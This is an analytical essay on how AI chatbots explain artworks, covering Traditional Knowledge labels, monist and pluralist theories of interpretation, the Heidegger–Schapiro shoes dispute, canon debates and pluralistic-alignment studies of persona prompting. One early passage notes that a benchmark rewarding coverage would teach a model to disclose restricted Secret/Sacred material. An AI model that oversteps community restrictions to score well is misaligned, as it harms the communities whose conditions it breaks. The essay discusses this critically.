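The Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels put some of this into museum records. Local Contexts, the non-profit organisation behind them, describes them in *TK Labels* as a way for communities to state their own conditions for sharing material that already circulates outside. Together with a related set for biological material, there are 30 labels, and each community can adapt the wording. These are a few of them, with suggestions for what an AI guide could do:

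| Label | What it tells users | What a guide could do |
|---|---|---|
| TK Attribution | Which community to credit | Name the community in every answer |
| TK Non-Commercial | The community doesn't want commercial use | Leave the material out of a paid app |
| TK Seasonal | Use depends on the time of year | Explain the work only in season |
| TK Community Use Only | The material usually stays within a family, clan or community | Refer the visitor to the community |
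| TK Secret/Sacred | The material was never meant for everyone | Say that it is restricted, and stop |

The Passamaquoddy elders used such labels when they corrected the library's record. They were willing to share the songs and their meanings for education in over 70% of the recordings, provided that the record included Passamaquoddy names and nobody used the songs commercially. The public learned far more about most of the songs, and the elders could still withhold the rest. Creative Commons, which normally promotes free sharing, and Local Contexts jointly recommend that heritage be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary".

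This is a problem for the usual tests, because a benchmark that gives marks for covering symbolism and philosophy would penalise a guide for respecting a Secret/Sacred label. A model trained to score well on it would learn to say more than the label allows.

The labels are also limited in practice because they inform people but don't block anything. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes them as metadata that travels with the data. As its title implies, that isn't enough once a model has learned from the data, because the model can repeat a sentence without its label. Retrieval is easier to control because the program can check a text's label before passing the text to the model, as long as it also tells the model not to replace withheld texts with what it learned in training.

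A museum could also abuse the idea by calling something restricted when it knows little about it. A label from the community makes this harder because visitors can see who set the restriction.

### A first explanation in many languages

Many neglected works have no public explanation at all, so even a slightly flat one in forty languages may be an improvement. A Yoruba speaker who can ask about Olowe's door in Yoruba gains something an English label doesn't offer. Kay and colleagues themselves suggest that models could offer alternative interpretations and bring back stories from history, especially for people isolated from their communities.

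Communities are also using AI for their own purposes. Solon (2026) reports in *Traditional Owners utilise AI and drones to find thousands of new Murujuga rock engravings* that the Aboriginal custodians of Murujuga, in Western Australia, are using AI and drones to find and record rock art. The custodians are running the search themselves, which is much closer to the CARE principles than a company's chatbot is.

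The objection is strongest against omission, because a rough explanation of an obscure print is usually better than none, and somebody can correct it later. It is weaker where the explanation leaves out a known maker or describes a living people as if they belonged to the past, because later models may repeat the mistake. It has no force for secrets, such as the details of a ceremony, because correcting the explanation later can't make people forget them.

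AI art explanations offered in many languages may still leave out the language of the tradition they describe. The First Peoples' Cultural Council in Canada, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine (2026) warn that companies are marketing AI language tools to Indigenous communities without explaining the risks, and that developers are violating principles of Indigenous data ownership.

A museum could reasonably let a model explain most works but check the sensitive ones itself first. It could take its categories from a 2019 Smithsonian directive, which Carroll and colleagues quote. Under that directive, sensitive content may include material that belongs to particular clans or societies, or that requires a certain level of knowledge to view and understand.

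### "Chinese art" and "African art" as units

The other objection is that grouping art into traditions is itself homogenising. "African art" covers Olowe's door, Ethiopian church painting and photography from Bamako, which have little in common besides the continent they come from. Carroll and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate of more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures in over 90 countries. Grouping artists by gender raises the same problem. Nochlin found no style that women artists share, so a chatbot that explained Leyster's work by her "feminine sensibility" would correct one mistake by making another.

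This objection is largely right. Archer could call Tagore's pictures "un-Indian" only because he had a fixed idea of what Indian art was, and well-meant corrections could repeat his mistake. If developers told a model to explain all Indian art through rasa, it would misread many Mughal portraits, whose painters also drew on Persian ideas, and it might describe Tagore's Cubism as not Indian enough, as Archer did.

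But the categories are hard to avoid when counting mistakes. To find out whether models make more mistakes about African sculpture than about Italian sculpture, researchers have to sort works into those two groups. A category that is useful for finding a gap can still be a bad explanation of any one work in it, so each work still has to be examined individually.

Crediting more specific groups helps somewhat. Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels can mark material as belonging to a clan, a family or several communities, so a record doesn't have to credit "Aboriginal culture" in general. But people in small groups disagree too. If a guide quoted one Arrernte elder on Namatjira's watercolours, visitors would hear a better-informed reading than most critics of the 1950s could give, but another elder might still disagree with it.

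## Whether an artwork has one correct interpretation

Monists, or singularists, think that each artwork has a single correct interpretation, so if two Arrernte elders disagree about what a Namatjira watercolour means, at least one of them must be wrong. Interpretive pluralists think that some works have several correct interpretations that cannot be merged into one, so the elders could both be right.

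A chatbot can harmlessly give every visitor the same correct reading of a painting if monists are right that an artwork has only one correct interpretation. But if it can have several, as pluralists hold, an accurate chatbot could still mislead people into thinking that no other reading is any good.

### The author's meaning

The best-known case for a single correct interpretation comes from the American literary critic E. D. Hirsch, whose *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) separates a text's meaning from its significance. *A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind* (Leschert, 1992) quotes his definition of meaning as "what the author meant by his use of a particular sign sequence". Significance is the relation between that meaning and something outside it, such as a later period or another reader's values. If we apply this to pictures, the meaning of Jamini Roy's paintings is whatever Roy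 meant by adopting the style of Bengal's village scrolls. That meaning stays the same whoever looks at them, though their significance for a historian of modernism or an American visitor can change.

Hirsch, in *The Aims of Interpretation*, argues that people separate things from their surroundings all the time. Someone can recognise yesterday's inkwell today even though its context has changed, and Hirsch thinks readers can recognise meanings in the same way. He adds that people who deny this don't apply their denial to their own writing, and gives the example of a theorist who thought correct interpretation was impossible but told Hirsch that his interpretation of the theorist's work was incorrect.

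The story shows only that some interpretations are wrong, which pluralists also believe. Hirsch then concedes that nothing in a text forces readers to look for the author's meaning, because they can construct many meanings from the same words. He considers looking for the author's meaning an ethical choice, and thinks readers should make it because he sees no other practical standard for a discipline that aims at knowledge. So his single correct interpretation exists only once readers have decided what they are looking for.

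Later philosophers disagree about how far an artist's intention determines a work's meaning. In the strongest version of intentionalism, described by Holloway (2025), an interpretation is correct if and only if it recognises what the author intended. An author could then make a work mean anything. Milder versions have this problem too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* imagines Agatha Christie announcing that Hercule Poirot is a Martian in disguise, which nothing in her novels strictly rules out. Moderate intentionalists, such as Noël Carroll and Robert Stecker, therefore count an intention only if it succeeds, which for some of them means that it fits well with the rest of the work. If it fails, convention and perhaps context determine the meaning.

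Hypothetical intentionalists, such as Jerrold Levinson, replace the artist's actual intention with the best guess that a well-informed audience would make from public information about the artist. This approach is useful for art whose makers left no diaries, though it sounds perverse that the guess would stand even if a diary later contradicted it. The interpretation also depends heavily on which audience is chosen. For Olowe's door, a well-informed audience would presumably be people who knew the palace at Ikere in the 1910s, rather than those who saw the door in London in 1924.

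Some monists ignore the artist's intentions. The critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that if an artist's intention succeeds, we can see it in the work, and if it fails, it isn't part of the work's meaning. Either way, critics don't need outside evidence such as the artist's diary. The usual counterexample is Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, which many of its first readers took for a real attack on religious dissenters. It was ironic, but arguably only because Defoe intended it to be. Beardsley still believed that close attention to a work's coherence would usually leave one correct interpretation, so people can reject the author's authority without becoming pluralists.

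### The case for several

Pluralists still reject some interpretations. *The Debate between Monism and Pluralism* (2005) quotes two conditions set by the philosopher Joseph Margolis. A reading has to be compatible with the features of the work that anyone can describe, and follow the standards of a continuing tradition of interpretation. The model's reading of "maternal love and serenity" in Delacroix's Medea fails the first condition, because she is holding a dagger.

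Margolis expects an artwork to have several acceptable readings because he sees no sharp line between what a work contains and what interpreters add to it. Anyone can see that a lot is going on near the edges of a Namatjira watercolour, but whether this is an Aboriginal element depends partly on what the viewer already thinks of as Aboriginal or English composition. Margolis therefore calls readings plausible instead of true, since two conflicting readings can both be plausible but can't both be true.

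In *Rightness and Reasons*, Krausz calls the pluralist view multiplism and denies that it leads to anarchy. For example, critics can interpret Van Gogh's *Potato Eaters* along formalist, psychoanalytic, Marxist or feminist lines. They can give reasons for preferring one of these interpretations, but the reasons may never be conclusive.

The four readings in this example may not conflict. A formalist writes about the dark colours and the grouping around the lamp, and a Marxist writes about the labour that produced the potatoes. Both could be right, and one long essay could include both. Pluralism is only interesting if two good readings give incompatible answers to the same question.

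Leonardo's *Last Supper*, which the monist Maxwell discusses in *Art as its Own Interpretation*, is a better test. Since Goethe, most people have thought that the painting shows the moment when Jesus announces that one of the disciples will betray him, which explains their shock. The art historian Leo Steinberg argued that its real subject is the Eucharist, because Jesus reaches toward the bread and wine and sits perfectly still. Maxwell answers that the correct account includes both. But the critics still disagree about how to combine them. Steinberg absorbed the betrayal into the Eucharist, while Michael Podro suggested that the Eucharist has its effect only if the shock of the betrayal is prominent. The dispute is now about emphasis rather than subject, and anyone writing a wall label still has to start with one of the two readings.

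Maxwell's own theory is that the one correct interpretation of an artwork, such as the *Mona Lisa*, is the artwork itself, and everything written about it is an aid. This preserves monism, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to write on a museum label.

### Different aims

Stecker argues in *Intention and Interpretation* that monism and pluralism are compatible because people interpret works with different aims. The question of what an author intended has one true answer, even if the intentions were inconsistent and nobody can now discover them. People who ask what a work could mean, or why it matters to a particular group, should expect several equally good answers.

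The dispute over Namatjira mixes these aims. Why he put so much detail near the edges of his pictures depends on his own habits and decisions. That question has one answer, though perhaps a complicated one, and Burn and Stephen may have got it wrong. A separate question, with many answers, is what the pictures can mean to an Arrernte family or to somebody who grew up with English watercolours.

Aesthetics Today's *Can there be a single, comprehensive, correct interpretation of an artwork?* (2013) objects to another part of Stecker's theory. Stecker holds that all the true interpretations of a work can be combined into one true interpretation, since joining true statements always gives a true statement. It argues that an interpretation also depends on the order of its sentences, so combining two good essays may make a bad one. Stecker's logic survives this, because the combined essay would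 contain nothing false. But the objection is serious for anyone writing a short text, which relies heavily on order and emphasis.

Stecker's view seems the most useful for judging AI explanations, because it takes into account what the user wanted to know. But the question "What does this painting mean?" doesn't specify an aim. A chatbot that answers with the artist's intention, or with the work's place in the history of Cubism, chooses an aim for the user, usually without saying so.

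### Van Gogh's shoes

A famous dispute about interpreting a single picture began with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In a 1936 lecture, which he published in 1950 in "The Origin of the Work of Art", Heidegger described a Van Gogh painting of a pair of peasant shoes. He saw in it "the toilsome tread of the worker", the damp soil, the loneliness of the path through the fields and worry about having enough bread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heidegger's Aesthetics* explains that he was using the painting to reach the truth of art in general.

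Van Gogh painted shoes several times, and Heidegger didn't say which picture he meant. In 1965 the art historian Meyer Schapiro wrote to ask when and where he had seen it, and Heidegger replied that it was at an exhibition in Amsterdam in March 1930. In *The Still Life as a Personal Object*, Schapiro (1968) identified it as a picture painted in Paris in 1886 and argued that the shoes belonged to Van Gogh himself, "by that time a man of the town and city". He thought Heidegger had projected his own feelings about peasants and the soil onto the canvas. Schapiro saw the picture as a piece of a self-portrait. In support, he cited Gauguin's story that Van Gogh said he had kept an old pair of shoes because he wore them when he went to preach to workers in Belgium.

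Most scholars accepted Schapiro's facts for decades, until Wrathall (2025) checked them in *Heidegger and van Gogh's Shoes*. The Amsterdam exhibition that Schapiro relied on opened in September 1930, more than five months after Heidegger's visit. It also included a third painting of shoes, which Schapiro had missed. Heidegger could have seen that painting in The Hague in March 1930, or several others on a trip in 1931. Wrathall's best guess is the 1888 painting that Schapiro missed. Van Gogh called it a still life of old peasant shoes, and the Met's *Shoes* reports a suggestion that the shoes belonged to Patience Escalier, whose portrait he painted around the same time.

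The Paris painting may not show the artist's own shoes in the way Schapiro imagined, either. The Van Gogh Museum's *Shoes* cites an acquaintance who said that Van Gogh bought old work shoes at a flea market and walked through mud to make them dirty enough to paint. If so, he owned the shoes but had not worn them through the hardships of his life. Wrathall adds that a painter can use his own shoes as models for a peasant's, so knowing who owned them doesn't establish whose shoes the picture shows.

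In "Restitutions", a chapter of *The Truth in Painting*, Jacques Derrida criticised both men for being so eager to return the shoes to an owner. He also pointed out that the shoes may not be a pair and could be two left shoes, an argument that Gere takes up in *Footnotes*.

These disagreements are of different kinds:

| Disagreement | What could settle it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Did Heidegger see the exhibition that Schapiro had in mind? | Its dates | No |
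| Which painting did he mean? | Letters and travel records | Probably the one from 1888 |
| Whose shoes did Van Gogh paint in Paris? | Witnesses | One says they came from a flea market |
| Are they a pair? | A close look at the picture | Unclear |
| Is the picture about the artist's life or about how people rely on things? | Perhaps nothing | Open |

The first four questions are factual, although nobody may ever find out which painting Heidegger meant. A question that nobody can answer may still have only one correct answer, so a lack of evidence does not support pluralism.

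The last case is different because Schapiro and Heidegger asked different questions about Van Gogh's painting of shoes. Schapiro asked what the shoes meant to Van Gogh. By Wrathall's account, Heidegger asked what equipment is, and thought the painting had taught him that equipment is both useful and something people rely on, usually without noticing. A newly discovered letter from Van Gogh could prove Schapiro right or wrong about the artist's intention, but it couldn't show that viewers learn nothing about reliance from looking at the painting.

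Wrathall concludes that nearly everything Schapiro claimed is false, which goes a bit too far. Heidegger may still have meant the Paris painting, so Schapiro was wrong to be certain but not necessarily wrong about the picture. Schapiro's charge that Heidegger projected his own ideas onto the painting is also partly right. Heidegger wrote that no clods of earth stick to the shoes, then described the dampness of the soil on the leather. He may have been describing what the shoes suggest, but readers can look at the picture and decide whether it suggests dampness to them.

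A chatbot that always called the shoes Van Gogh's own would match most of what scholars wrote between 1968 and 2025. Even Heidegger's defenders repeated Schapiro's factual claims, so training a model on both sides' writing would expose it to the same unchecked claim from each.

### Value pluralism and relativism

Even people who agree on the facts and on what a picture means can disagree about which part of it matters most. Isaiah Berlin, an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, held a view called value pluralism. It says that there are several basic values, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, that they can conflict, and that there is no common unit for weighing one against another. A judge who shows mercy may have to give up some justice, and the loss is real even if the decision is right.

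Berlin insisted that this wasn't relativism. A relativist treats a conflict of values like a preference for coffee over champagne, with nothing to discuss. Berlin thought people could understand why a distant society valued what it did, even if they would hate to live in it, because human beings have enough in common. He took this idea partly from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who believed that only a harsh and violent society could have produced Homer's poems, and that later societies gained other things but lost the ability to write like that. Vasari, by contrast, described the history of art as progress.

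Value pluralism is also different from interpretive pluralism, since it concerns what is worth caring about and not what works mean. People can hold either view without the other:

- Hirsch believes in one correct meaning, but he refuses to give any single kind of significance a privileged status, and defends judging literature by mixed standards.
- On the value-maximising theory, interpreters should look for readings that make a work more rewarding. This appeals to a single kind of value, yet several readings of Kafka's *Metamorphosis* could be equally rewarding.

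Relativism about interpretation holds that a reading is only ever right for some person or group. Margolis confusingly calls his own view "robust relativism", although his two conditions rule out many readings. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes closer to the relativism of Berlin's coffee drinker when it attributes disputes between equally acceptable readings to differences in taste. That may be true of two critics who like different things in a novel, but it doesn't describe well an Arrernte elder and an English curator who have different reasons for caring about the same watercolour, since each could explain those reasons to the other.

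### Defending the canon

A chatbot that mostly repeats the canon could be doing what a good critic would do. David Hume made the classic argument for trusting critics in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He accepted that beauty depends on people's responses, but he thought that some people respond better than others. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who have sound sense and delicate taste, have practised judging art and compared different works, and are free from prejudice.

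Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. Judgments about paintings can't be checked this way, so Hume relied on time instead. Fashion and envy can make a bad poet famous for a while, but people still admired Homer after two thousand years, in countries with different religions and governments.

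This is a reasonable argument that Homer is good, but a much worse argument that forgotten works are bad, because they were never put to the same test. Nobody could admire Judith Leyster's work under her own name while dealers were selling it as Frans Hals's. Hume also failed to meet his own condition that critics be free of prejudice. In a footnote to another essay, he claimed that Black people had no arts, although bronze casters in Benin had been producing masterpieces for centuries.

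Barbara Herrnstein Smith's *Contingencies of Value* (1988) denies that a work's survival is evidence of its merit in the way Hume thought. Once a work has survived, for whatever reason, teachers assign it and later writers imitate it, so it helps form the tastes by which people judge it. Hume's judges get their practice on works that are already famous, so their agreement partly reflects their training. This explains how a work could survive without deserving to, but it doesn't show that any particular work did. Reputations also change more than this theory might suggest, as Rembrandt's did.

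Others defend the canon as a shared stock of references. Hirsch made this case in *Cultural Literacy* (1987), which lists about 5,000 names, phrases and dates that he thought literate Americans know. He argued that newspaper and textbook writers assume readers have this knowledge, so schools that don't teach it harm poor children most, because richer ones pick it up at home. This argument supports keeping Picasso in the canon as long as people keep mentioning him, whether or not he was a better artist than Gaganendranath Tagore.

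That is a good reason for a chatbot to explain who Picasso was, and even to list him among the painters everyone should know, but it is no reason to explain Tagore by comparison with him. Common references also differ between countries. Students in China learn set interpretations of Chinese paintings that few Americans could name.

John Guillory's *Cultural Capital* (1993) disagrees with both the canon's defenders and its critics. Guillory thought the critics were wrong to treat the list of authors like a parliament in which each group needs representatives. He thought it matters more who gets the education to read difficult works and write about them, and that a more diverse syllabus at an expensive university doesn't change this.

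By this standard, AI explanations could do some good however canonical they are, because they reach people who never took an art history course. In the experiment with poems, the people who enjoyed the poems more with AI were those who had taken no humanities courses. But Guillory was concerned with the ability to interpret, and someone who copies a finished interpretation hasn't necessarily gained that ability.

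### Choosing in a few sentences

A chatbot that answers in three sentences can't set out a dispute as a book does. One argument says that it therefore needs something besides accuracy to guide it:

1. Several readings of the work are defensible.
2. A short answer can give only one of them, or has to put one first.
3. Accuracy rules out the indefensible readings but doesn't rank the others.
4. So the choice needs a reason beyond accuracy.

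The third step is the weakest because defensible readings can have very different amounts of evidence behind them. If they answer the same factual question, the best-supported one should come first. For example, a chatbot asked whose shoes Van Gogh painted can answer from the evidence and indicate how uncertain the answer is, without needing a theory of value.

The step holds when readings serve different aims. Strong evidence about how Namatjira learned watercolour doesn't make an account of his training better than a less certain account of what the land meant to him, because the two answer different questions. Choosing by the amount of evidence would also favour whatever people have documented most, which for Namatjira is likely to be his lessons with Battarbee.

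A developer also can't avoid choosing between interpretations by having the program pick one at random or only describe the work. Picking at random gives each interpretation an equal chance, but that is a choice based on fairness rather than accuracy, and the visitor may prefer the most helpful interpretation. Cleveland's ban on interpretation in its descriptions works because curators write about meaning elsewhere on the page. A chatbot that never interpreted anything would leave people with whatever they already believed.

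The argument works, but for fewer cases than it first seems to cover. In those cases, a chatbot could prefer the reading that best fits the user's purpose, the one the artist's own community considers important, the one that most helps the user see something in the picture, or the one other people will expect the user to know. Berlin would expect these reasons to conflict, and there is no formula for weighing them, but some ways of choosing are still worse than others.

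One bad way to choose the aim of an interpretation is by the artist's origin. If a chatbot explains Picasso's borrowing from African sculpture by what he wanted to do, and Tagore's borrowing from Cubism by where he got it, each answer may be accurate and defensible, but together they repeat the double standard that Mitter described. The chatbot can fairly explain the two artists in different terms if it has a reason other than one of them being Indian. Researchers could test for this double standard by sorting answers about borrowing according to whether they focus on purpose or source.

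### Who answers for the reading

Teachers and curators make the same kind of choice every day. Few of them could state their reasons in full, but people can ask for them. *The Debate between Monism and Pluralism* distinguishes two sides of interpretation. It is an event that happens in a culture, through habits and assumptions that the interpreter may not notice. It is also an act that commits the interpreter to being ready to defend the reading as true, sincere and appropriate.

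A chatbot's explanation fits the first half of this very well, since it comes from patterns in an enormous amount of other people's writing. The second half is harder to apply. If a visitor asks why it chose a reading, the chatbot will produce reasons, and they may be good ones. They needn't be what led to the first answer, though, and tomorrow the same chatbot may defend a different reading to someone else without having changed its mind. (Human critics also invent reasons afterwards, but their readers can hold them to what they published.)

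A name also helps readers judge a claim. Readers can more easily resist Archer's verdict on Tagore when it comes with his name and the year 1959, because they can look up what else he wrote and who answered him. Schapiro signed his essay and cited his evidence, so Wrathall could compare it with the exhibition catalogues 57 years later. If a chatbot's output includes the sentence "Tagore never fully mastered Cubism", readers have no name to look up. But names can also lend a reading too much authority, as Schapiro's probably did. Hullman and colleagues cite Roland Barthes's view that giving a text an author closes off its meaning, and they describe the search for an author behind AI output as an attempt to fix the definitive interpretation.

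In some ways, a chatbot's interpretation is easier to challenge than a curator's or a teacher's. Many wall labels are unsigned, and hardly any visitors write to the museum about them. Students may not want to contradict the person who marks their essays. They can argue with a chatbot at any hour without risking a lower grade.

If a student convinces a teacher that the class has been too hard on Tagore, next year's students may hear something different. If enough visitors object to a label, the museum can replace it. But a user who talks a chatbot out of the same harsh view of Tagore normally changes only that conversation, and the next user gets the original view. The company that made the chatbot can be identified, but probably nobody there chose that reading of Tagore or can explain why the chatbot gives it.

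A teacher with a bad reading affects perhaps thirty students at a time, and the teacher next door may have a different one. A popular chatbot's default reading reaches far more people, so its developer's responsibility is closer to an encyclopedia publisher's than to a teacher's. Encyclopedias address this partly by attributing views to the people who hold them. A chatbot can do the same even in a three-sentence answer about Namatjira. Writing "Burn and Stephen argued in 1992 that the busy edges are an Aboriginal element" adds only a few words to the claim, and it shows visitors whose view they can dispute.

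## Ways of presenting more than one interpretation

Crediting a reading to Burn and Stephen shows visitors whose view they are getting, but they still get only one. A chatbot could also give several readings at once, let the visitor pick one, or give different readings to different visitors. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define these three options precisely enough to test. They call them Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. (The "Overton window" is a political term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)

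### Three readings of a Benin plaque

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot about a brass plaque from the royal palace of Benin, an Edo kingdom in what is now southern Nigeria. Casters made it in the sixteenth or seventeenth century, and it shows a king, or oba, between two smaller attendants. The chatbot could explain it in at least three ways:

- **Edo court history:** The plaque hung in the palace with hundreds of others. The oba's coral beads mark his rank, and the leaves engraved behind him are associated with Olokun, the god of the sea and of wealth. Much of the brass came from trade with the Portuguese.
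- **The looting of 1897:** British troops captured Benin City, sent the oba into exile and took thousands of objects, many of which ended up in museums in Europe and America. On this reading, the most important thing about the plaque is how it got into the gallery and whether it should go back. Germany agreed in 2022 to transfer more than 1,000 Benin objects to Nigeria.
- **European formal analysis:** The figures face the viewer, the composition is symmetrical, and the high relief stands out against a flat, patterned ground. The German curator Felix von Luschan wrote that Benvenuto Cellini, the Renaissance goldsmith, could not have cast such works better. He meant this as high praise, but it measures Benin against Florence.

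These readings are mostly about different questions, so all three can be right. The remaining decision is which of them to tell a visitor about, and how much to say about each.

### Showing the range of reasonable answers

A chatbot with Overton pluralism gives every reasonable answer to a question, so it would give all three readings. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

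The second half of that definition can let weak claims about art count as reasonable. People at Igbo-Ukwu, in southern Nigeria, were casting fine bronzes centuries before any Portuguese ship arrived. Yet after 1897, some European writers supposed that casters in Benin, also in southern Nigeria, must have learned their skill from the Portuguese. If enough people still believed that story, it would count as reasonable, and a chatbot might list it next to the court's own history as another point of view. This is false balance, which makes a weak claim look as well supported as a strong one.

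Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they add that the models of the time were bad at this. It also helps to separate facts from judgements. British troops took the plaques, so "some people say they were looted" is false balance, but people disagree about who should have them now, and that dispute has more than two sides. In 2022, an American group representing descendants of enslaved people sued to stop the Smithsonian from giving up its Benin bronzes, because Benin's kings had received some of the brass in payment for captives. An answer with one paragraph for Nigeria and one for the museums would look balanced but leave this group out.

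In tests for *PERSPECTRA* (2026), models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion. A chatbot that does this could split the court reading into "historical", "symbolic" and "spiritual" perspectives and appear to offer three interpretations.

Post-training seems to push models toward this form of pluralism, at least on simple questions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared versions of Llama 2 on contested yes-or-no questions, with five answers to each question. The version without post-training mostly answered yes or no. The post-trained versions gave both sides in a single answer much more often, but their repeated answers were also more alike.

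Newer models still leave out many viewpoints. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight models covered people's viewpoints on 60 questions, with help from 1,208 Americans. The average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means full coverage.

Those people represented the United States as a whole. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) searched for studies that tested each form of pluralism against the views of real people. They found four on Overton pluralism, all using a general population, and none that checked coverage for a particular country or subgroup. So apparently nobody has asked Edo readers whether a chatbot's range of views includes theirs.

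### Letting the visitor choose

With steerable pluralism, the visitor names a perspective and the chatbot answers from it. The answer must be faithful to that perspective, not merely different. For example, someone who asks for Edo court history should learn about Olokun and the oba's beads rather than get a formal analysis with the word "Edo" added.

Offering other interpretations on request suits a student who already knows what to ask for, but it does little for a visitor who has never heard of the British looting of Benin in 1897 and so wouldn't know to ask about it. A menu of perspectives would help, but a button labelled "Edo perspective" suggests that Edo people share a single view. They have disagreed, for example, about whether returned bronzes belong with the oba or in a public museum.

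Developers also have to decide which perspectives to allow. A history teacher might reasonably ask how a British officer would have described the plaque in 1897. The answer could be useful in a lesson, but somebody could also copy it without the label identifying it as the officer's view, leaving a defence of the looting.

### Matching the views of a population

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some group would give it:

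**P(chatbot gives y | x, g) ≈ P(people give y | x, g)**

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group. If 30% of the group would explain the plaque in terms of the looting, then about 30% of the chatbot's answers should too.

Sampling interpretations in proportion to how many people hold them is useful for simulating a survey, but it suits a museum guide poorly. A visitor who asks once gets only one interpretation, chosen more or less at random. Common views are also favored simply because they are common, and most people have no view of Benin plaques at all. If the developer used published text as a substitute for a population, the views of whoever had published most would appear most often.

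The choice of group matters a lot too, as an invented example shows. It adapts one by Wu and Bodhwani to the plaque, with equal numbers of visitors in the two cities:

| | Court history | Looting and return | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Benin City | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| People in London | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Chatbot's answers in Benin City | 20% | 30% | 50% |
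| Chatbot's answers in London | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| All the chatbot's answers | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The chatbot matches the overall figures but has the two cities the wrong way round, so a developer who checked only the totals would find no error. The usual measure of the error is half the sum of the differences. In Benin City this is (40 + 0 + 40) / 2, or 40 percentage points, so 40% of the answers there would have to change.

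Showing a range of interpretations seems the best default for a museum, with the option to choose a perspective for visitors who want to go further. Matching how common each interpretation is in a population makes more sense for checking a system than for answering a visitor.

### What each method takes

A museum or developer has several ways to get more than one reading out of a chatbot:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
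|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective prompt | A sentence about the user or the viewpoint | One reading shaped by that sentence | Very little money, but a risk of stereotypes |
| Expert persona with supplied knowledge | A profile of a critic and reference notes | A more specialised commentary | Experts' time to write and check the notes |
| Several attributed sources | Passages with their authors and dates | Readings credited to named people | Permissions, and choosing the sources |
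| Community text | Writing by people connected with the work | Their own account | Time, payment and consent |
| Signed and revised text | A draft, a named reviewer and corrections | A dated text with a history | Staff time for as long as the text is online |

### Prompts that set a perspective

The easiest method is to add a sentence such as "I am a nurse" to the question. Samela, Daga and Mulholland, in *Investigating Vividness Bias in Language Models Through Art Interpretations*, tried this in 2023 with Google Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. In a pilot study, they used Paula Rego's *Little Miss Muffet*, in which a giant spider with a human face creeps up on a girl. When the user was a man described mainly by his profession, Bard's interpretation shifted to career matters and put less emphasis on the fear.

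For their main test, Samela and colleagues chose *Berry Dress*, a work by Alice Maher in the Irish Museum of Modern Art, and gave Bard 205 pairs of traits, such as "Asian" and "nurse". They then noted which trait had most shaped each interpretation. It was profession in 81 cases, gender in 39, sexual orientation in 35, and age and race in 25 each. They call this vividness bias, a psychology term for the way striking information draws attention away from equally important information.

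Bard seemed to treat being white, male or heterosexual as normal, and these traits rarely affected its interpretations, while being African or Asian often did. An African visitor could therefore get a reading about being African, whether or not they wanted one, when a white visitor's race would not have come up.

The exact ranking isn't reliable because the researchers ran each prompt only once, on a single artwork and a model that Google has since replaced, and the counts depend partly on how many prompts included each trait. A user who says "I am a nurse, interpret this for me" is also asking for some mention of nursing. But the pattern is worrying for a museum that wants to tailor its explanations, because a visitor's identity is a poor guide to what they want to know about a plaque. A visitor can ask for a specific reading, such as "Explain how the court used this", without saying who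 they are.

Asking for many perspectives can also add topics without adding many points of view. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared AI-written reviews of 100 books with reviews by people on Goodreads. They sorted sentences into topics, such as plot or disappointment, then grouped reviews by their mix of topics, treating each mix as a perspective. When a small Gemini 2.5 model wrote as different personas, its coverage of the topics in the human reviews rose from 72% to 98%, but its coverage of the perspectives rose only from 29% to 34%. A second set of human reviews covered 98% of the perspectives.

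A mix of topics isn't quite a point of view, and reviews of similar length and structure may be grouped together whatever they argue. Star ratings are a simpler check. GPT-4.1 mini gave books an average of 4.07 stars by default and 3.48 with personas, very close to the human average of 3.52. But its ratings still varied only about half as much as people's, so it wrote too few glowing or angry reviews. For the plaque, the equivalent would be twenty personas who all mention coral, brass and 1897 and reach the same mild conclusion.

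### Expert personas and supplied knowledge

A longer profile and reference material might produce a reading closer to a specialist's. Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and Yi (2025) tested this in *A Structured Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing Interpretive Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, using the *Twelve Months*, a series of Chinese court paintings by Giuseppe Castiglione, an Italian who worked for the Qing emperors. They wrote profiles of eight critics, including the Song-dynasty poet Su Shi and the Victorian critic John Ruskin, and supplied notes on Chinese painting. A classifier then scored the models' commentaries and 163 texts by nine art historians.

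With its profile and notes, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 0.31 to 0.61 for "profound insight" and from 0.33 to 0.70 for detailed analysis, but fell from 0.52 to 0.30 for clear logic. That fall may not matter much, because the human experts averaged only 0.09 for clear logic. They also averaged only 0.40 for profound insight, well below Qwen's 0.61. It is more likely that the classifier responds to how a text sounds than that Qwen had more insight into Castiglione than nine art historians.

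The best result came from an invented persona called Mama Zola, an elderly oral historian and textile artist from a village in Senegal. With her profile and the notes, Qwen scored 9.2 out of 10, the same as the human experts, and all of its commentaries matched one of the expert types. This is odd because Mama Zola is supposed to interpret art through ritual and ancestors and to have little interest in Western theory. Commentaries that really did this should have differed from what specialists in Qing painting write. Yu and colleagues also list her and the Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō among the personas with Chinese cultural backgrounds.

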